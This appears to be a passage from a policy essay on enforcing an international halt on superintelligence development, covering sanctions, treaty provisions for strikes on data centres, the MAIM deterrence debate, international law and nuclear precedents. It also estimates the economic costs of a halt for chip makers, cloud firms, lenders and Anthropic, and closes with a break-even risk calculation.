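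If persuasion failed, members would turn to sanctions. They could ban imports of AI services from non-members, restrict other trade, freeze assets and refuse visas. The agreement's ban on helping with forbidden research would also apply to members' citizens abroad. MIRI wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to evade the ban, and it would discourage those with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states. Paying former AI developers to do other work, as the draft agreement suggests, would also make them more expensive to recruit.

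Sanctions work best when every large economy enforces them. A country cut off by either the United States or China has often been able to trade with the other, so an agreement led by both would have an advantage that most past sanctions lacked. But some chips and components would still get through, as smuggling into China shows.

### When the drafts allow force

The last step is to disrupt the banned project. Article XII of both drafts would let a member take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that any state, member or not, was working or about to work towards superintelligence in breach of the limits. These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They would have to be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies members would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker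 would publish its reasons, the targets and the conditions for stopping. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

No vote would be needed before an attack, but the Executive Council would review it afterwards. The version by Scher and colleagues requires the council to reach consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Under the earlier draft, a majority of the council could condemn an attack by either country.

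Yudkowsky took a similar position much more bluntly in *TIME* in 2023. He wanted countries in a moratorium to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He was describing how governments should enforce an agreement, not calling for private violence.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, whether or not a treaty exists. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think the threat of sabotage would make each government hold back, a result they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with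 covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

| | Who would act | What would trigger it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Members of a moratorium | A large computing cluster outside the agreement | End all large training runs |
| Scher and colleagues | Any member | Credible evidence of banned work towards superintelligence | Protect a halt until superintelligence can be built safely |
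| Hendrycks and colleagues | Any state with the means | A rival's attempt at dominance | Preserve the balance of power |

MAIM does not depend on a halt and would let ordinary AI development continue. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations. They think threats of sabotage could gradually lead to inspections and enforceable agreements. Under the draft treaties, states would instead agree on limits and inspections first, then threaten force to uphold them.

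### Can sabotage stop a project?

The best-known precedent for sabotaging an AI project is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), it probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of the chips in a 100-day training run, the remaining chips could finish about 12 days late. Operators could also restore a saved copy of the model or cut the power before the damage spread. In the war games the essay describes, sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them.

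Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large data centres are easy targets, because they are hard to put underground and depend on fragile supply chains. Both sides are partly right, because the effect of an attack depends on how quickly the victim can replace what it loses. The United States could replace a destroyed cluster from its next chip deliveries, but a non-member under the coalition's chip ban might wait years. Sabotage is therefore a stronger threat against an isolated state than between the great powers MAIM was mainly designed for. But a strike would not destroy copies of the trained model stored elsewhere.

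*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* adds that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see and damage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* warns that if better security made a project resistant to spies and hackers, only the threat of missile attack would remain.

### Where to draw the line

A threat deters best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fully automated AI research as one trigger. MIRI objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a government could keep advancing in small steps without ever clearly crossing the line. METR's finding that AI had already sped up Anthropic's work illustrates the problem, since the models still mostly assist people. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would have the foresight to act in time.

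Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to intervene. If it took only days or weeks, as some fear, there would be too little time to intervene once the line was crossed.

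MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at chip production or at the concentration of chips in data centres. Foreign governments can observe both, and a breach at that stage would leave more time for talks. But an early line would also cover harmless projects. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. If a university in a non-member state trained another model the size of the UAE's Falcon 180B, that presumption would apply to it, but bombing the university would not be proportionate.

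### False alarms and nuclear powers

Most of the buildings that intelligence agencies flagged in countries outside the agreement would not hold banned projects. Suppose the agencies examined 1,000 buildings, ten of which held banned projects, and their methods caught nine of the ten but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest. They would flag about 29 buildings, about 20 of them wrongly. Inspectors could demand entry to a flagged building within 24 hours in a member state but not in a non-member, so governments would have to rely on intelligence where its mistakes are hardest to correct.

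Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which had obstructed weapons inspectors, as a precedent for their Protective Actions. The invasion of Iraq five years later is a warning, because the United States and its allies went to war over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had, and the war killed well over 100,000 people.

Nuclear deterrence offers less guidance here than the name MAIM suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* compares the two with a simple model. A state that strikes first gains *V* if it destroys its enemy's arsenal, which happens with probability π. If it fails, it suffers damage *D*, and it pays a fixed cost *I* either way. It breaks even when

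*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize must be worth 910 to justify a strike with a 10% chance of success, but only about 12 if the chance is 90%. Missile submarines keep that chance low, so each side can safely wait. The paper argues that in an AI race, the losing state could not strike back once its rival had a superintelligence that obeyed it. If the rival lost control of the superintelligence, the losing state would suffer too. Waiting is therefore dangerous, and fear of the outcome pushes states to act early, when the evidence is weakest. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM cannot rely on retaliation. They say it never did, because it relies on states sabotaging a project before it succeeds.

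Seven countries besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons, including Russia. Striking a Russian data centre would be riskier than striking one in most other countries, so military threats are credible mainly against countries that cannot hit back hard. Whether any strike is worth the danger depends on how much it would reduce the risk from AI. If a strike had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point to save lives on average, counting only people alive now. A strike that delayed a project by only a few weeks would probably not lower it that much.

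### What international law allows

The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states. Its main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, which the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* describes as a response to an actual or imminent armed attack. Article XII invokes self-defence on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. Few governments would now accept that a training run is an armed attack. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

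Treaty members could agree not to complain about strikes on one another, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. The Security Council could authorise force against such a state. If the United States and China both wanted this, they would still need seven more votes and no veto from Russia, France or Britain. Seeking authorisation would also mean presenting the evidence to other governments before anyone attacked.

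Cyberattacks are less clearly illegal. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* says most would fall below the threshold for a use of force, though other rules would still apply. Many commentators think Stuxnet crossed that threshold, but no state has officially said so.

The war in the Gulf showed that states will attack data centres. *Clouds of war* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in March 2026 the first documented case of deliberate military attacks on commercial data centres. Moffet and Travers (2026) report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. They judge the Iranian strikes likely war crimes, but say too little is known about the American and Israeli strikes to decide. The laws of war allow an attack on a site that makes an effective contribution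 to military action, unless the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A bomb cannot hit only one customer's servers, and the same building may hold hospital records. The drafts would reduce this danger by requiring members to keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible, but the requirement would not bind non-members.

### Different rules for members and non-members

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes an agreement under which only members could own AI chips that might be dangerous without supervision. A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself and could ask for a ruling. A non-member would have neither right, even though members could bomb it. The United States and China would also keep the best existing models while telling others not to build their own.

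The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is similarly unequal, since it recognises five nuclear powers and forbids everyone else to join them. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament and share civilian technology, and most countries accepted. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. None of the three has faced a Security Council sanctions regime like North Korea's, and in 2008 supplier countries exempted India from their ban on civilian nuclear trade.

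An AI coalition could weaken the charge of double standards by applying one training limit to all countries and letting non-members challenge the evidence against them. It would also have to reassure non-members about what happens after the halt, when members might build superintelligence together. *Demonstrating Restraint (2026)* proposes that the United States show adversaries it would not threaten their existence even if its AI made that possible, which would give them less reason to start a preventive war. A coalition could make the same commitment to states outside it.

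### Taiwan and North Korea

Taiwan began a secret nuclear weapons programme after China's first test in 1964. Inspectors found irregularities in the 1970s, and Taiwan promised to stop under American pressure, but some work continued. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied its plutonium. Taiwan depended on the United States for arms, protection and reactor fuel, so the threat of losing them was enough to make it comply without military force.

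North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium in 1992. The United States considered bombing its reactor in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate Seoul, and negotiated a freeze instead. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. UN sanctions since then have damaged its economy without making it disarm, partly because China, its main trading partner, has never wanted to push the government to collapse.

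Both programmes were discovered early, so detection alone does not explain why they ended differently. Taiwan needed its protector, while North Korea could threaten a neighbour, and a larger power was unwilling to let it collapse. Most states with many AI chips are closer to Taiwan's position because they need foreign chips and trade. Taiwan's own participation would be essential, but its disputed status could complicate formal membership. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does with nuclear rules. Russia is closer to North Korea's position, although advanced chips would be much harder for Russia to make than plutonium was for North Korea.

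Iran shows how the use of force can disrupt inspections. Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. *Reuters' IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says (2026)* reports that by November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites or see another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it had declared in 2025. A strike on a non-member's data centre could likewise destroy the known chips and make any others harder to find.

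## What a halt would cost and who would bear it

A halt would interrupt an enormous investment boom, even if every country accepted it. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that American investment in AI data centres and their equipment will average 3.6% of national output a year from 2025 to 2032. Canals, railways and electrification each took a smaller share. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together invest over $800 billion in 2026. That is about 2.5% of US output of roughly $32 trillion, though some of the money goes abroad or to other kinds of computing.

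The losses from a halt overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. A lower share price mostly reflects sales and profits that investors no longer expect. Some losses are also gains for other companies. About two-thirds of Nvidia's revenue is operating profit, and a cloud company that stops buying Nvidia's chips keeps that money.

### Costs that shrink if existing models stay in use

The MIRI draft would leave existing models in service, while Miotti's would shut the larger ones down. The choice affects every kind of cost:

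| Cost | If existing models stay in use | If they must shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Lost chip sales | Most sales, apart from replacements | Nearly all sales |
| Data centres without a purpose | Mainly unfinished ones | Finished ones too |
| Unpaid debts | Mainly loans for unfinished sites | Loans for working sites too |
| Lower share prices | Chip makers fall most | Developers and cloud companies also fall steeply |
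| Slower growth | Investment drops, but businesses keep today's tools | Businesses lose the tools as well |
| Delayed medicine and science | Future advances | Present uses too |

The milder version would help chip makers least. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 93% of it from data centres. If a chip lasts five years, replacing a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents would take 8 million a year, less than designers now ship in a quarter. Sales would fall by nearly four-fifths, and by more at first because most of the chips are too new to need replacing.

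Of the losses from a halt, delayed medical and scientific benefits are the hardest to measure. Many scientific models are small enough to fall below the limits. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, less than a third of the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. The largest version of ESM3, a 2024 model that helps design proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP, so a bigger successor would need an exemption. The main loss would be discoveries that require more capable general models, and nobody knows how many of those there would be.

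### Growth, jobs and share prices

US output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in information-processing equipment grew at 37.4%, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports an estimate that AI could be driving about a third of US growth.

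The direct loss from a halt would probably be smaller than that, because the United States imports much of the equipment and imports are subtracted when output is calculated. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth in the third quarter as investment in computers and software added. This leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people in the United States.

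Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Some of these workers could move to other projects. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) says that businesses in several regions can't find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. But high mortgage rates hold back housing, so homebuilders might not hire quickly unless rates fell.

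Falling share prices could do more damage to ordinary businesses than lost chip orders. Baker thinks richer households have been spending their stock market gains. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* includes a stress test in which AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in a severe case. Economists often assume that people spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. At that rate, annual spending would drop by $300 billion to $420 billion, or about 1% of US output if Americans held all the shares. The test describes a market correction, not a halt, so these figures are only a rough guide.

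### Who fails first if orders stop

AI developers pay cloud companies for computing power, and cloud companies use that income to pay lenders and buy more chips. The largest cloud companies can draw on profits from their other businesses. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave depend on borrowing, often using their chips as collateral.

Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) describe the terms of these loans in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*. A lender typically advances 70% to 80% of the value of the chips. It wants a customer with a strong credit rating to sign a contract, usually for five years, that requires payment even if the customer doesn't use the capacity. In deals that Nvidia guarantees, banks also want the project's cash flow to be at least 1.3 times its debt payments. At exactly that ratio, the owner can still cover its payments if cash flow falls by up to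 23%.

If orders for new chips stopped overnight but existing models stayed in use, specialist companies with unfinished data centres would probably fail first. They would owe interest on buildings that earned nothing and might never receive chips. Their lenders would lose money next. In Chicago Booth's stress test, credit losses total $60 billion to $140 billion and fall first on private-credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. Much of the money in these funds belongs to pension plans and endowments. Banks would lose less because borrowers usually have to repay them before other lenders.

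Owners of working data centres might do better than lenders expect. PREA Quarterly (2026), a magazine for property investors, warns that chips lose value faster than their leases run. Chips lose value largely because better ones replace them, so a halt to new chips would slow the decline. However, developers would also stop using chips for large training runs, and the spare capacity could push rents down.

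Nvidia would lose most of its revenue but would probably survive for some time, since it made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the October quarter. The danger is its existing commitments. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) puts its supply commitments at $390 billion, equal to six quarters of profit at that rate. Nvidia has also promised to rent chips from some specialist cloud companies at agreed prices, typically for six years, if they can't find enough other customers. A halt could cut Nvidia's income and trigger those guarantees at the same time.

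Broadcom has a similar problem. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for less than the debt, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, would have to cover the difference. A halt that triggered this guarantee would also leave Broadcom less able to honor it.

### Anthropic's bills

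Anthropic's filing of 2 November listed $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with some payments due as late as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The earlier total includes at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

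Anthropic has $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. It must pay $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, and it expects the total to reach $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If all its revenue stopped and it spent money on nothing else, it could pay these bills for about 20 months.

Anthropic could survive a halt much more easily if its models stayed in service. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. That nearly matches the next year's compute bills but leaves little for staff and other costs, and the bills rise later. Customers can also leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Under a worldwide halt, they would have no better new model to switch to, but if only American companies stopped, they could move to Chinese models that kept improving.

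Some of these losses could happen without a halt. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, cite a survey in which almost 40% of fund managers named the big cloud companies' AI spending as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market. A fair estimate of a halt's cost would leave out losses that a market correction would have caused anyway.

### A sudden halt or an announced one

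Advance notice of a halt would let companies cancel some spending before it was wasted. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments carry conditions or termination rights. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic can end most of its agreement with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice.

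Nvidia would need more than three years to use up $390 billion of supplies, because at its current margins the goods it sells cost it about $29 billion a quarter. With a year's notice of a halt, it would use less than a third of them and be left with the rest unless suppliers agreed to cancel those orders.

Germany's exit from nuclear power shows how much timing can affect the cost of a halt. In 2000 the government agreed with the power companies on a gradual phase-out and set how much more electricity each reactor could produce. It extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. The companies sued, and in 2016 the constitutional court ruled that they were entitled to compensation for some of their losses. The government eventually agreed to pay about €2.4 billion.

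Advance notice would not protect shareholders, because share prices would fall as soon as investors believed the announcement. It would also give developers a chance to rush through large training runs and stockpile chips. Governments could avoid much of this by applying the training limit at once and reducing chip orders over a year or two. New chips would still accumulate during that time, so inspectors would have to track them to monitored sites.

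### Which countries have most to lose

The United States would lose the most money, but Taiwan would probably lose the largest share of its economy. Nvidia's data-centre sales are running at $430 billion a year, equal to about 1.3% of US output. Nvidia spends roughly $117 billion a year on the goods it sells, which would equal about 13% of Taiwan's annual output of roughly $900 billion if all of it went there. The true share is lower because South Korean companies supply much of the memory, but Taiwanese factories also make chips for Nvidia's competitors and assemble many of the servers.

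The Netherlands depends less directly on AI. ASML's sales of about €33 billion in 2025 equalled nearly 3% of Dutch output, although much of that money went to foreign suppliers. ASML would keep some of its orders during a halt because its machines also make chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers.

China would lose fewer sales because its own AI chip industry is small. Nvidia already assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres in its forecast for the next quarter. Chinese developers would lose the chance to overtake American ones, but they would no longer have to match American spending on training.

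Gulf investors could lose money both as owners of planned data centres and as shareholders in American AI companies. Reuters lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund with stakes in OpenAI and xAI, among the partners expected to pay for Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure plan.

### What compensation could change

No government could fully compensate shareholders for losses of $10 trillion to $14 trillion. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the US government's yearly revenue. Covering credit losses of up to $140 billion would cost less than half a percent of one year's US output, so governments could afford to help pension funds that had lent money for unfinished sites. They would need to exclude loans made after a cut-off date, or lenders would finance more projects in the hope of a payout. Governments could also pay construction workers' wages for a time and retrain them to build housing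 or power lines.

The big cloud companies might accept a halt with little compensation. They now invest more cash than their operations bring in, and a halt would let them cut that investment sharply while still renting out the chips they own. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. A binding halt would meet that condition and save every developer the cost of training the next model.

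Chip makers have the strongest reason to resist, because nearly every version of a halt would end their growth. Governments could promise to buy a minimum number of replacement chips each year and lower the production limit in steps. Guaranteeing Taiwan and the Netherlands each a share of that work would give them a reason to join early.

The longer a halt is delayed, the more it would cost. Nishball and colleagues, whose company sells services to lenders, expect AI debt to exceed $7 trillion by 2029. As more people hold that debt, more will oppose a halt.

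### A break-even calculation

If a halt costs *C* a year for *T* years, and a catastrophe would cost *L*, the halt pays for itself when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least

*CT* / *L*.

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13.7 million. At that value, the death of all 340 million Americans would cost about $4,700 trillion. The last column of the table uses $1 million a life instead, which makes the loss $340 trillion. Both totals include only Americans alive today and do not discount later costs.

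| Yearly cost to the US | Needed cut, one-year halt | Needed cut, ten-year halt | Ten-year halt at $1 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $320 billion (1% of output) | 0.007 points | 0.07 points | 0.9 points |
| $1 trillion (about 3%) | 0.02 points | 0.2 points | 2.9 points |
| $3.2 trillion (10%) | 0.07 points | 0.7 points | 9.4 points |

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. In the middle row of the table, a ten-year halt would have to lower that chance by 0.2 points, to 9.8%, to be worthwhile. In the worst case in the table, it would have to remove almost the whole risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would reject a ten-year halt in the middle row, because even a perfect halt could lower the risk by only 0.1 points.

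The calculation must also account for the chance that a halt fails. If a halt would halve a 10% risk but had only a one-in-five chance of holding, the expected reduction in risk would be one percentage point. Any danger the halt created, such as a war over enforcement, would have to be subtracted from that reduction.

If a halt lowered US growth by one percentage point a year, output would be about 1% smaller after one year, and 10% smaller after ten, than it would have been without the halt. Measured against today's output, the total loss over the decade would be about $18 trillion. To justify that loss, the halt would need to cut the risk by nearly 0.4 percentage points.

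Delayed medical progress could matter more than any of the financial costs. About 3 million Americans die each year. If more capable AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 300,000 more deaths, a loss of about $4 trillion at the government's value per life. That would add 0.09 points to the break-even for each year of the halt. The loss would be much smaller if better models mainly sped up laboratory work and clinical trials still took years.

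### Objections to the sum

The most obvious weakness is that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), but the warning does not establish a probability. Surveys collect opinions, which differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The table can therefore show which beliefs would justify a halt, but not which are correct.

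The value placed on a catastrophe is also doubtful. Officials estimate the value of a life partly from the extra pay people accept for slightly more dangerous jobs, and those choices are a poor guide to what a whole population would pay to survive. Counting people in other countries or future generations would make the loss far larger. With a loss that large, the same formula could justify enormous spending on almost any imagined danger, however unlikely. This objection is weaker against someone who puts the risk at 10% than against someone who puts it at one in a million.

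A national total also doesn't show who bears the losses. It counts a dollar of a billionaire's share losses the same as a dollar of a builder's lost wages, although the builder may lose their home. Compensation can reduce that unfairness without changing the total much.

Comparing a halt with doing nothing may be the most misleading part of the calculation. Suppose a ten-year halt costing $1 trillion a year would cut the risk by two percentage points, and stricter testing costing $50 billion a year would cut it by 1.9. The halt far exceeds the 0.2 points required in the table's middle row. But it would cut the risk by only 0.1 points more than testing, for an extra $9.5 trillion. At the government's value of a life, that extra spending would have to cut the risk by about 0.2 points to be justified, so testing would be the better choice. The halt would be better if testing cut the risk by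 only one point.
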